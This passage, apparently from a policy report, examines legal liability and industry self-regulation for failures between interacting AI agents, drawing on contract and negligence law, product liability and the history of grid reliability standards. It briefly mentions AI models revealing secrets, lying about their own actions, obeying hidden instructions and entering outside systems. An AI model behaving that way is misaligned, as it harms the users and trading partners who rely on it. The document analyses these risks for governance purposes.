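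The operator that notices the failure should open the record and send it to the other operator within a day, even if most fields are empty. Article 73 likewise allows an incomplete first report. Each side then adds its own entries and cannot delete the other's. Without the line for missing records, an investigator who finds a gap months later cannot tell whether somebody lost the data, never recorded them or is withholding them.

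The form deliberately has no field for fault. The first timeline of the 2003 blackout did not assign fault either, and ENTSO-E left liability to the national authorities. Companies will write more freely about what their agents did if they do not have to admit fault. A lawyer may still advise them to write as little as possible, and a promise of confidentiality will not always overcome that advice, as the Spanish case showed.

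The two operators need the full record, but others could learn from a much shorter one. The marketplace could remove the names and prices and publish the type of failure, the duty that nobody owned and the repair. Another buyer could then check its own order form for an undefined delivery date. If the same model version appears in records from many companies, its vendor should also be told, because those companies can't repair the model themselves.

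## Deciding who answers for the harm

The incident record for the cup order has no field for fault, but somebody still has to pay for the rush premium and the spoiled promotion. The replays don't settle who should pay, because a clearer message from either company would probably have prevented the failure. Courts will mostly have to decide such disputes under rules they developed long before AI agents existed.

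An outsider's claim is separate from a claim between the operators. The manufacturer also delayed another customer's order, and that customer only has to show that the manufacturer broke its promise, whichever agent misunderstood the other. The manufacturer needs much more evidence to recover any of what it pays that customer from the café chain.

### What a company owes the public

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers.

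The CMA works with the regulators for finance, data protection and communications in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). In March 2026 the forum published a discussion paper, *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), which says that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance". On 30 October the four regulators published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal agents. The financial regulator has also reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports.

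These principles have already affected one product. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on 24 November, and the CMA (2026) reported that Meta had made its terms fairer after several weeks of discussions. The regulator does not want the terms to surprise consumers about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

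None of this determines how two operators should share the cost of the harm, so they have to rely on their contracts or on the general law. The DRCF paper acknowledges that opaque exchanges and cascading errors between agents may make responsibility harder to establish. Organisations that responded to the forum's consultation asked the regulators to clarify who is responsible. The paper also leaves contractual issues aside, as the law firm Lewis Silkin points out in *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026).

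### Contracts that software makes

An AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense, which means a person or company that can commit another to a deal. Pinsent Masons notes that software has no legal personality in English law, so nobody can sue it. Courts treat its actions as those of a person or company, normally the one using it. In the United States, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets two companies' software form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The café chain therefore could not get out of the cup order by showing that no employee had read it.

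To win a contract claim, the chain would have to prove that the contract required the cups to be in its shops by 1 June, that the manufacturer failed to get them there, and that this caused the loss. The first point would be the hardest to prove, because under English and American sales law the seller delivers at its own place of business unless the parties agree otherwise. If the order specified only "delivery by 1 June", the manufacturer would have a good argument that it had kept its promise. The chain could point to anything that implied arrival at the shops, such as the shops' addresses on the order or where earlier orders had been delivered.

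If neither meaning is more reasonable, there may be no contract. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), a buyer agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, and the buyer and seller meant different ones, so the buyer did not have to pay. That outcome would be awkward for cups already printed and delivered.

Even if the chain won the argument over meaning, it might recover only part of its loss. In *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), a carrier delivered a broken mill shaft late, and the mill stood idle. The owners could not recover their lost profits, because the carrier had no reason to know that the mill could not run without the shaft. The cup manufacturer would likewise owe little for the spoiled promotion if nobody had mentioned it. The chain's agent could have improved its chance of getting the cups on time and its legal position by writing "for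 a promotion that starts in our shops on 1 June".

Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company must also honour a deal it did not authorise if it led the other side to reasonably believe that its agent could make the deal. The chain that cut its agent's limit to $10,000 but left in place a signed credential showing $20,000 would probably have to honour the $16,000 order.

The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which countries can choose to enact, limits this kind of exposure. A company can't rely on an action by the other side's software if the other side could not reasonably have expected the action and the company knew or should have known this. For example, a manufacturer that receives an order for 100,000 cups from a customer that always buys 10,000 should probably know that the customer could not reasonably have expected its software to place that order.

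It is harder to say what a company "knew" when it too acted through software. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced that question in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), probably the closest decided case. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded with an automated program. In April 2017 a fault at the exchange cut off its supply of outside prices. Its software then began closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, which meant buying ether at whatever price was offered. B2C2's program, which used a fallback price when it lacked market data, sold them ether for about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day.

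The court held that the trades were binding and that Quoine had broken its own terms by reversing them. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer knew when writing the program and up to the time of the trades. That test works for a program that does exactly what its programmer specified. A language model may quote a price that neither its developer nor its operator foresaw, so their state of mind would reveal much less. Courts have had little chance to adapt the test because few cases about liability for AI had reached them by July 2026, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

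A marketplace can avoid some of these arguments by making every operator accept the same terms. The terms can define delivery, specify which records count as evidence and cap what each side owes. But the marketplace writes them and has a reason to exclude its own liability. The terms also don't bind outsiders, such as a retailer whose web form an unknown agent has filled in.

Operators could also borrow a rule from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. It applies when two companies agree on a security procedure for catching errors in transmitted messages and only one of them follows it. That company can cancel the effect of a faulty message if the other would have caught the error by following the procedure too. A court then only has to find out who ran the check, which is much easier than working out why an agent made a mistake. The statute doesn't cover messages that arrive intact but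 are misleading, though a contract could apply the same rule to them.

### Negligence when both sides contributed

Companies without a contract usually have to sue for negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, was careless, and caused a foreseeable kind of harm. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group led by the legal industry, concluded that English law can mostly handle AI harms without a special regime, as SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports. Its statement isn't law, but English judges have adopted earlier ones on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*

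Most harm between trading agents is purely financial, which makes it harder to recover compensation. In *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), contractors digging up a road carelessly cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that batch. It could not recover £1,767 for four more batches that it had no power to melt, because that loss did not result from damage to its property. A company that lost sales because other companies' agents froze a marketplace would have the same difficulty. Claimants have a better chance under English law if they reasonably relied on a careless statement by somebody who had taken responsibility for it, which may help a buyer who received a false stock figure.

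To decide whether a defendant's act caused the harm, courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without it. The replays of the cup order suggest that the cups would usually have arrived on time if either agent had made clear what its date referred to. A civil court only needs to be more than 50% sure, so it could find that each omission caused the loss.

But suppose the chain's agent orders 100,000 cups by mistake, and a fault in the manufacturer's software would have turned any order from the chain into 100,000. Each company can truthfully show that the loss would have happened without its own error. To prevent everyone from escaping liability, courts sometimes relax the usual test and require a claimant to prove only that the defendant made a material contribution to the damage. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*, the taskforce expanded its analysis of that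 approach in its final statement and also covered contributory negligence, which reduces what a careless claimant can recover.

Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, so it may not help an operator to argue that nobody can foresee an AI system's errors. The operator could cite the taskforce's draft, which defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that "autonomous" was meant to capture unpredictable outputs, opaque reasoning and limited control by the user. But published experiments weaken the defence. Since Shekkizhar and colleagues published their catalogue of failures in October 2026, an operator whose agent reveals a customer's price limit can hardly claim that no one could have expected it.

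The defence works better for companies further from the harm. Legal IT Insider reports that the taskforce does not think developers of general-purpose models will usually be liable for unforeseeable harms downstream. The operator, who chose what the agent could do, is therefore the more likely defendant.

The law on employees doesn't transfer neatly either. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer was careful. But the employee must have done something legally wrong, which software cannot do. A claimant may do better with a non-delegable duty, which stays with a company even when it gives the work to somebody else. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) lists both among the subjects that the final statement develops. The CMA's comparison with employees is about consumer law and would not by itself make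 one operator liable to another.

### Product liability and its limits

Under product liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* explains that the European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive to include standalone software, and that courts may presume a defect or a causal link in certain cases. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement the directive, according to Amos-Stone's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime?* It will cover products that reach the market after that date.

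Suppose a family uses one company's agent to track electricity prices and another's to run the heating. On a freezing night, the first agent reports a high price, the second turns the heating off, and a pipe bursts. Each company can show that its agent worked as designed. But the directive requires courts judging whether a product is defective to consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A heating agent that lets pipes freeze whenever another agent reports a high price may therefore be defective even if it passed every test on its own.

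A court can also order a company to disclose relevant records, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that its product was defective. If both companies are liable, the family can claim the whole loss from either.

The café chain could not use the directive, because only individuals can claim under it, and only for injury, damage to property or lost data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business. The European Commission also proposed making fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Disputes between businesses therefore still fall largely under each country's ordinary law.

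Britain may follow part of the EU's approach. The Law Commission's *Product liability* says claimants there can have serious difficulty proving defect and causation in technical cases. The commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, opened a consultation in October 2026. It proposes counting AI systems as products and adding online marketplaces to the parties that may be liable. Where evidence is exceptionally hard to get, courts could presume a defect unless the defendant disproved it, and a risk-sharing mechanism would be available. The commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

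### Proposals in the United States

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But it is unclear whether a model's creator or the business using it would be liable. The main federal hacking law also requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent acted on its own.

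Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they don't put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. Victims would not have to prove carelessness under Trahan's bill, but developers would pay for mistakes that only an operator could have prevented, such as giving an agent an outdated spending limit.

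Other proposals concern what an agent's provider owes its own user. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would require an agent with access to a person's email and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) similarly proposes a duty of loyalty for companies that develop or deploy consumer agents. Such a duty could help a shopper whose agent revealed their price limit or favoured its provider's partners, but it would not settle how to divide a loss between the shopper's provider and the retailer.

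### Five ways to divide a loss

Suppose a seller's agent requests the same $100,000 payment twice. The marketplace notices and suspends the order but doesn't tell the payment provider, whose agent pays again without checking for duplicates. The seller is insolvent and disappears with the second payment, so the buyer has lost $100,000. A court assigns 50% of the fault to the seller, 30% to the marketplace and 20% to the payment provider.

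The simplest rule is that the operator whose agent acted pays for the harm. Victims then know whom to approach, and every operator has a reason to restrain its own agent. But at a boundary, several agents have acted. If "acted" means carried out the final step, the payment provider bears the whole loss, even though it was the least at fault.

Economists often prefer to charge whoever could have prevented the loss most cheaply. If a check for duplicates costs the payment provider $2,000 a year and the marketplace $30,000, the payment provider should bear the loss, because it will then buy the check. In October 2015, American card networks similarly moved the cost of counterfeit-card fraud in shops to whichever side, the bank or the merchant, had not adopted chip cards. That rule was easy to apply because everyone could tell who had a chip reader. The cheapest safeguard against a misunderstanding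 between agents is usually harder to identify, and a court may be tempted to charge the richest company.

Dividing the loss by fault seems fair to most people and gives every careless party some reason to improve. But it is expensive, because nobody can measure whether a marketplace was 30% at fault. Lawyers will argue over the figure, and their fees may exceed the loss from a late box of cups. Fixed shares avoid this. Since October 2024, when a fraudster tricks someone in Britain into making a bank transfer, the sending and receiving payment firms have generally had to split the refund equally, up to a total of £85,000. The victim doesn't have to wait while the firms argue, but a careful firm pays as much as a careless one.

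Assigning shares of fault also doesn't settle who covers the share of a party that can't pay. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can seek contributions from the others. The table assumes that the insolvent seller pays nothing and the other two divide its share in proportion to their fault.

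| Party | Share of fault | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller (insolvent) | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Marketplace | 30% | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Payment provider | 20% | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| **Buyer recovers** | | **$50,000** | **$100,000** |

The buyer had no part in the failure, so it seems fairer for the marketplace and the payment provider to bear the risk of the seller's insolvency. They also chose to deal with the seller and could have demanded a deposit. Several liability would encourage companies to put risky agents into subsidiaries with no assets. But joint liability can be harsh. If the marketplace were insolvent too, the payment provider would owe the full $100,000 despite being only 20% at fault. Joint liability might also lead careful companies to refuse to deal with small ones.

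Some American states compromise by imposing joint liability only on parties with at least half of the fault. That would not help the buyer here, who would again recover $50,000, because the only such party is the insolvent seller.

A platform or insurer could instead run a pool. If 500 operators each paid in $1,000 a year, the pool could cover five losses of this size without anyone having to prove fault. Operators with insurance may take less care, so the pool would need to charge more to those with bad records. The pool faces a bigger threat if many operators use the same model. If one faulty update caused 20 such losses in a week, claims would reach $2 million and the pool could pay only 25% of that amount.

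For most marketplaces, a combination of rules would work better than any single one. An innocent outsider should be able to recover the full loss from any operator that contributed to it. The operators should then divide the cost according to the duties each had accepted, with a pool to cover members that can't pay. For small losses, equal shares are good enough.

### Whether responsibility becomes too diffuse

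Some writers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for what a chain of agents does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004, arguing that the makers and users of learning machines cannot predict them well enough to deserve blame. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a recent version from the journal *Digital Society*, a "responsibility cascade" in which moral responsibility diminishes over the steps of an agent's work. A gap may exist in law as well. Stanciuc reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that current law might leave nobody liable if an agent did something that would be criminal for a person to do. Stan likewise found no settled answer about who was responsible after the summer's breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

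Naming a responsible person may not solve the problem. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. SmarterArticles warns that an employee who signs off on an agent may end up in that position. This is a good objection to naming an individual employee, but it is weaker when the responsible party is an organisation that can change the system, buy insurance and refuse to connect.

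Separating blame from payment also helps. Product liability law, for example, already makes people pay for harm they did not intend or foresee in detail. A group at Harvard has proposed sorting agents the way medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever actually controls the agent. But when two operators' agents interact, each operator may control an agent that contributed to the harm.

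Assigning duties in advance solves much of this problem. If the marketplace had agreed to notify the payment provider of a suspended order, the buyer would only have to prove that no notice arrived, and nobody would need to explain why the seller's agent requested the money twice.

Missing records need a separate rule, because an operator could otherwise avoid liability by keeping none. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they had been of the finest quality. The EU directive's presumption against a company that won't disclose evidence follows the same logic. Operators could agree that if the marketplace has no record of sending a notice, a court or arbitrator will presume that it sent none.

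Such a presumption should be rebuttable, since a small company may lose a log through an honest mistake. It should cover only records that the operators agreed to keep. Otherwise they would have a reason to store every message forever, including their customers' private details. If neither side kept the agreed records, the presumptions cancel out, and splitting liability equally is a reasonable fallback.

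The gap exists when nobody broke a duty. If thousands of shopping agents switch energy retailers at the same moment, for example, every operator may have kept complete records and done everything it promised. No presumption would apply, and a court may leave the loss with whoever suffered it. A pool is most useful in these cases.

### Penalties and compensation after blackouts

Power companies can pay a penalty for breaking a reliability standard without paying anything to the customers who lost power. After the 2011 blackout, FERC and NERC settled with several organisations over alleged breaches of reliability standards. The Imperial Irrigation District, whose transformers had disconnected early, agreed to a penalty of $12 million. Of this, $3 million went to the US Treasury and NERC, and the utility had to spend the other $9 million to improve reliability. Arizona Public Service, which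 operated the line that failed first, settled for $3.25 million, and Southern California Edison for $650,000. The operator of California's grid settled for $6 million, and the western reliability coordinator for $16 million.

These penalties total $37.9 million, or about $14 for each of the 2.7 million customers who lost power, but the money was not compensation. The investigators had to establish what a standard required and whether the company had done it. They didn't have to add up spoiled food and lost sales or connect those losses to a particular relay setting. A regulator can therefore penalise a breach that harmed nobody.

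Customers who want compensation have to rely on other law, which often protects the utility. American utilities' supply terms commonly exclude liability for interruptions unless the company was grossly negligent, and even gross negligence may not be enough. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a 77-year-old tenant sued Con Edison after falling on a dark staircase during New York City's 1977 blackout. Con Edison had already been found grossly negligent in another case, but the tenant's contract with it covered only the electricity in the apartment, and the landlord had the contract for the stairs. New York's highest court rejected the claim against Con Edison because it feared that liability to everyone affected by a blackout would have no manageable limit.

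Agent operators can keep penalties separate from compensation without leaving victims with so little compensation. A marketplace might charge a member $1,000 each time it fails to send a required notice, whether or not anyone loses money. If somebody loses $100,000, the marketplace's rules on sharing losses would apply separately. The charge should not count towards what the member owes the victim. Paying it should also not count as admitting liability for the loss, because members would then contest even small charges for fear of losing a much larger claim.

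## Making the duties binding

A marketplace can charge a member $1,000 for a missing notice only because the member accepted its rules. A company that dislikes the rules can leave, or never join, and still send its agent to other companies' web forms. Reliability standards for power companies were similarly voluntary for almost forty years, until Congress made them legally binding.

### From voluntary rules to law

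The 1965 blackout left parts of the Northeast dark for about 13 hours. Congress considered giving a federal agency authority over grid reliability, but utilities replied that they had more expertise and could scrutinise themselves. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (Macey, Welton and Wiseman, 2024) explains that twelve regional organisations of utilities founded NERC in June 1968, partly to forestall federal regulation. NERC wrote voluntary criteria and reviewed companies' plans, but it could not penalise anyone.

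This worked tolerably well while local monopolies ran the grid. A utility could recover the cost of precautions from its customers, and everyone knew whom to blame for an outage. In the 1990s, Congress and regulators opened the transmission lines to competing generators, and some companies could no longer pass those costs on. A federal task force convened in 1997 called the voluntary system "clearly unsustainable". NERC wanted enforceable rules too, and in 1999 it led a group that drafted the legislation. Congress had still not passed it when the 2003 blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force made mandatory compliance, with substantial penalties, its top recommendation.

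The Energy Policy Act of 2005 let FERC certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards, and FERC chose NERC the next year. NERC submitted 107 standards, many of them adapted from its voluntary rules. FERC approved 83, and they became enforceable in June 2007. Decades of voluntary work had therefore produced rules that Congress could make binding, but agent operators have no comparable body of rules yet.

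### How a standard is written and enforced

For most of the time since then, a standard has gone through these steps:

1. Anyone can propose a standard, and FERC can order NERC to write one on a particular subject.
2. A team consisting mostly of industry experts writes a draft, and NERC publishes it for comment.
3. The industry votes in ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators and large consumers. At least 75% of the registered voters must take part, and the average "yes" share across the segments must reach two thirds. A segment with 100 voters counts no more than one with ten.
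4. NERC's independent board adopts the standard and sends it to FERC, which can approve it or send it back but cannot rewrite it.
5. Regional bodies audit the companies, typically every three years for those with central roles such as transmission operators. Companies also report their own violations.
6. The regional body proposes a penalty based on the risk, how far the company fell short, its record and whether it came forward. The company must also fix the problem. It can appeal to NERC, then to FERC and finally to a federal court.

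The 2005 law allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, a limit that has since risen with inflation. Florida Power & Light, for example, settled for $25 million after a blackout in 2008.

Standards can take a very long time because the industry drafts and votes on them. The rules for disturbance recorders came more than ten years after the Task Force recommended them. A supervisor's deadline probably speeds this up. NERC submitted its data-centre rules about four months after FERC ordered them, although it had already started writing them.

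### Whether mandatory standards worked

The 2011 blackout is the most obvious evidence against binding standards. It came four years after the standards became enforceable, and investigators again found two of the causes of the 2003 blackout. Companies had not studied the weaknesses of their systems well enough, and staff knew too little about the state of the grid as the failure developed, even though the standards already covered both subjects.

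One blackout is weak evidence, and the number of large blackouts can't show whether the law worked either. The Task Force compared the 2003 blackout with six earlier large outages, the first in 1965. That makes seven in the 42 years before the standards became enforceable, or one every six years, though starting the count with a blackout slightly overstates the rate. At that rate, one would expect about 3.25 in the 19.5 years since. If only the 2011 blackout counts, the total is well below that, but chance alone would produce one or none about 16% of the time. Adding the Florida blackout and the Texas outages of 2021 brings the total to three, almost exactly the old rate.

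Data on smaller outages have a different problem. Macey and colleagues cite a tenfold rise in major US outages between the mid-1980s and 2012, but most of that period came before the standards were enforceable. Most outages also start on local distribution lines, which NERC does not regulate.

Violation counts are even harder to interpret. They rise when NERC adds standards or companies look harder for their own mistakes, so a high count may reflect better enforcement. A more informative measure is whether a particular cause of failure became rarer after a standard covered it. The decline in tree contacts is an encouraging example. In 2003, three of FirstEnergy's main lines failed after touching overgrown trees. A mandatory standard now sets minimum clearances, and trees rarely grow into major lines. But after 2003, many utilities had a strong reason to trim trees whatever the law required.

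The Texas outages of February 2021 show that companies can disregard good advice when it isn't binding. NERC had described in detail how power plants failed during a cold snap in 2014, but Texas companies ignored its recommendations. At least 210 people died during the 2021 freeze, and estimates of the economic cost range from $80 billion to $130 billion. NERC's first mandatory standards on preparing for cold weather took effect in 2023. But the 2011 blackout is evidence that companies can break even a binding rule without anyone noticing in time.

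### Whether an industry can police itself

Macey and colleagues argue that self-regulation needs three conditions, all of which have weakened on the grid. The industry must know more than outsiders, its members must have reasons to police each other, and its interests must roughly match the public's. Nuclear power is the classic case, because one serious accident could ruin every company in the business.

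Utilities still know a great deal about conventional power plants, but this expertise is less useful for a grid with more batteries, wind and solar power. Established utilities remain a dominant voice in NERC and can vote on rules that burden the companies building the new equipment, which are often their competitors. FERC must defer to NERC's technical judgement, which limits FERC's ability to correct any bias. The professors would keep NERC as a technical adviser within a more public system, with a different board and voting body.

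Rick Sergel, a former president of NERC, defended the model by saying that the grid is only as strong as its weakest part. What happens on one company's system affects the next, so each company wants its neighbours to be careful. NERC's leaders also dispute the professors' diagnosis. Its chief executive, James Robb, told the Senate in 2023 that conventional plants were closing too fast. NERC may see caution where the professors see bias towards older plants, and the outage data don't show who is right. The professors' criticism of the voting is more convincing because it doesn't depend on who is right about renewable energy. Companies with a financial interest in keeping rivals out should not have so much control over the rules for entry.

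Agent operators as a group meet the three conditions less well than utilities did in 1968. A café chain, a payment provider and a software company have little in common, and each can profit from another's mistake. The merchant whose agent hid its 40 tents, for example, had no stake in the shopper's success. The conditions are easier to meet within a single marketplace, where one scandal could drive customers away from every seller.

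### Contracts and platform rules

A marketplace can bind operators without waiting for Congress. Its rules apply to every company that joins, whichever model it uses, and can cover the boundary between agents in as much detail as members will accept. The rules also work across borders. If a German manufacturer and an Australian café chain agree to arbitration, either can enforce the result in more than 170 countries under a 1958 treaty, with limited exceptions.

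The marketplace is harder to discipline. It owned four of the eight duties in the cup order, and a small seller can hardly fine it for neglecting one. If strict rules slow sales, sellers may also move to a marketplace without them, much as competition made reliability harder to pay for in the 1990s. Payment networks are in a stronger position to enforce strict rules, because a shop can change marketplaces more easily than it can give up card payments.

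### Proposals for a supervised industry body

Some writers want to apply NERC's model to AI directly. In an article for CEPA, a think tank, Christopher Covino proposes that AI companies write and enforce standards, while a government agency approves the standards and can ask for new ones. Covino objects that US policy puts obligations on businesses that deploy AI, such as banks and hospitals, but not on AI developers. He compares this to regulating drivers but not carmakers. He also cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that led to mass flight cancellations at Delta. Delta faced investigations, while Covino expected CrowdStrike to escape legal consequences.

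This is a good argument for regulating developers as well, because one faulty model update could affect many operators at once. But NERC's standards apply to the companies that own and run the grid, not to those that make its transformers and relays. Covino's version would therefore leave out the companies most like NERC's members. Covino accepts that industry might capture such a body, and that self-regulation of the grid took decades to develop.

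In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates US stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the plan. Developers of the most advanced models would submit them up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of deployment in the United States. If the tests revealed major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

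Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who endorsed the idea, according to Fortune (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency that could block a release from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

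Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, fills in many of the missing details. Members would be developers with a model trained using at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors, and a levy on computing providers would fund the body. The proposal also avoids a weakness in FERC's powers. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard but can do little if the result is inadequate, whereas the SEC can add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them. The AI body's supervisor could likewise write a rule itself if the body failed to produce a good one.

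This design would impose duties on deployers mainly when they use foreign or open-weight models. For example, a company could deploy an open-weight model only if the model was on a register, and would have to attest that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. Neither rule would require the company to warn a trading partner about a suspended order.

The real FINRA regulates such boundaries. Its Uniform Practice Code sets out how brokerage firms should confirm trades with each other and what they should do when one firm does not recognise a trade. It also specifies that delivery in an ordinary trade takes place at the buyer's office. The cup order needed this kind of rule, but the proposals for AI are modelled on FINRA's governance and omit this part of its rulebook.

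### Objections from CFR and Cato

Nguyen and colleagues support the general idea but worry about who pays. Credit-rating agencies took fees from the companies whose debt they rated, and the 2008 financial crisis badly damaged trust in them. The CFR article therefore recommends that no industry money be used to define what "safe" means. Companies could fund shared testing tools, and public-interest organisations would run the evaluations. The article also recommends certifying a developer's processes and monitoring continuously, because a test of one model on one day soon becomes outdated. This recommendation is the most useful one for agents, because their operators can change their instructions and tools at any time.

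The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects self-regulation to turn gradually into government control. Congress intended the SEC to stay in the background when it set up self-regulation for stock exchanges in 1934, but it greatly expanded the agency's powers in 1975. Cato's article argues that the Constitution also leads to more government control, because it requires close public supervision of a private body that can shut a company out of a market. In a recent case, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. But closer supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

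Cato instead proposes several specialised bodies, in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, each under an agency that already knows the field. Government would still make the coercive decisions. This structure would suit agent boundaries better than one general body, since a payments regulator already supervises many of the companies that would have to stop a duplicate payment.

Two other writers disagree about how large a role government should have. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, would give self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role under public oversight. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator controlled by the White House.

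### What the companies signed instead

For a few weeks the Hassabis plan seemed to have a good chance. President Trump had already signed an executive order in June asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance on the tech*, 2026). In July the administration was considering an independent regulator (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Officials then circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled in August (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*).

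On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and a committee of independent directors (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

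The accord now has some deadlines. The companies are to hire their external auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews are to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and so has an interest in the answer, but the question is reasonable because each company in the accord will choose and pay its own auditor.

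The Paris Call of 9 November has more international support. Its signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no common limits on risk.

Both agreements touch on the boundary. Under the accord, companies are to keep their models from entering outside systems in unintended ways, and an alert under the Paris Call could reach a company's trading partner. But companies can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that Anthropic dropped a safety commitment because its competitors were not making the same one, and that OpenAI cut its testing time under similar pressure. The federal task force of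 the 1990s had the same worry about utilities.

### Why testing models is not enough

Tests before release can find some causes of failures between agents. An evaluator could measure how often a model reveals secrets, lies about its own actions or obeys instructions hidden in a message. It could also run pairs of models together. But most duties at a boundary arise after release and belong to companies the evaluator has had no contact with.

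Each of the six common duties has a precondition. To authenticate another agent, an operator has to decide whose credentials to trust. To check a claim, its agent needs access to the right records. An operator can't monitor, stop or record an order until the order exists, or notify a counterparty until one has been chosen. Both models in the cup order could have passed every test, because the problem was in the companies' own systems, which gave "delivery" two meanings.

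There are also too many pairs of operators to test. An evaluator might examine a dozen advanced models a year, but if only 1,000 operators use them, there are 499,500 possible pairs, each with its own combination of instructions, tools and definitions. In the Salesforce experiments, changing only the wording of a task affected whether an agent contacted the others.

A body for developers could still make the operators' work easier by imposing duties that only a developer can perform. For example, it could require developers to keep old model versions available for replays and to warn every operator about a faulty update.

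| Approach | Does it reach operators? | Does it cover the boundary? | Does it work across borders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and platform rules | Yes, if they join | Yes, in as much detail as members accept | Yes, for members, through arbitration |
| White House accord | Six companies, mostly as developers | Only unintended access to outside systems | Nobody can enforce it anywhere |
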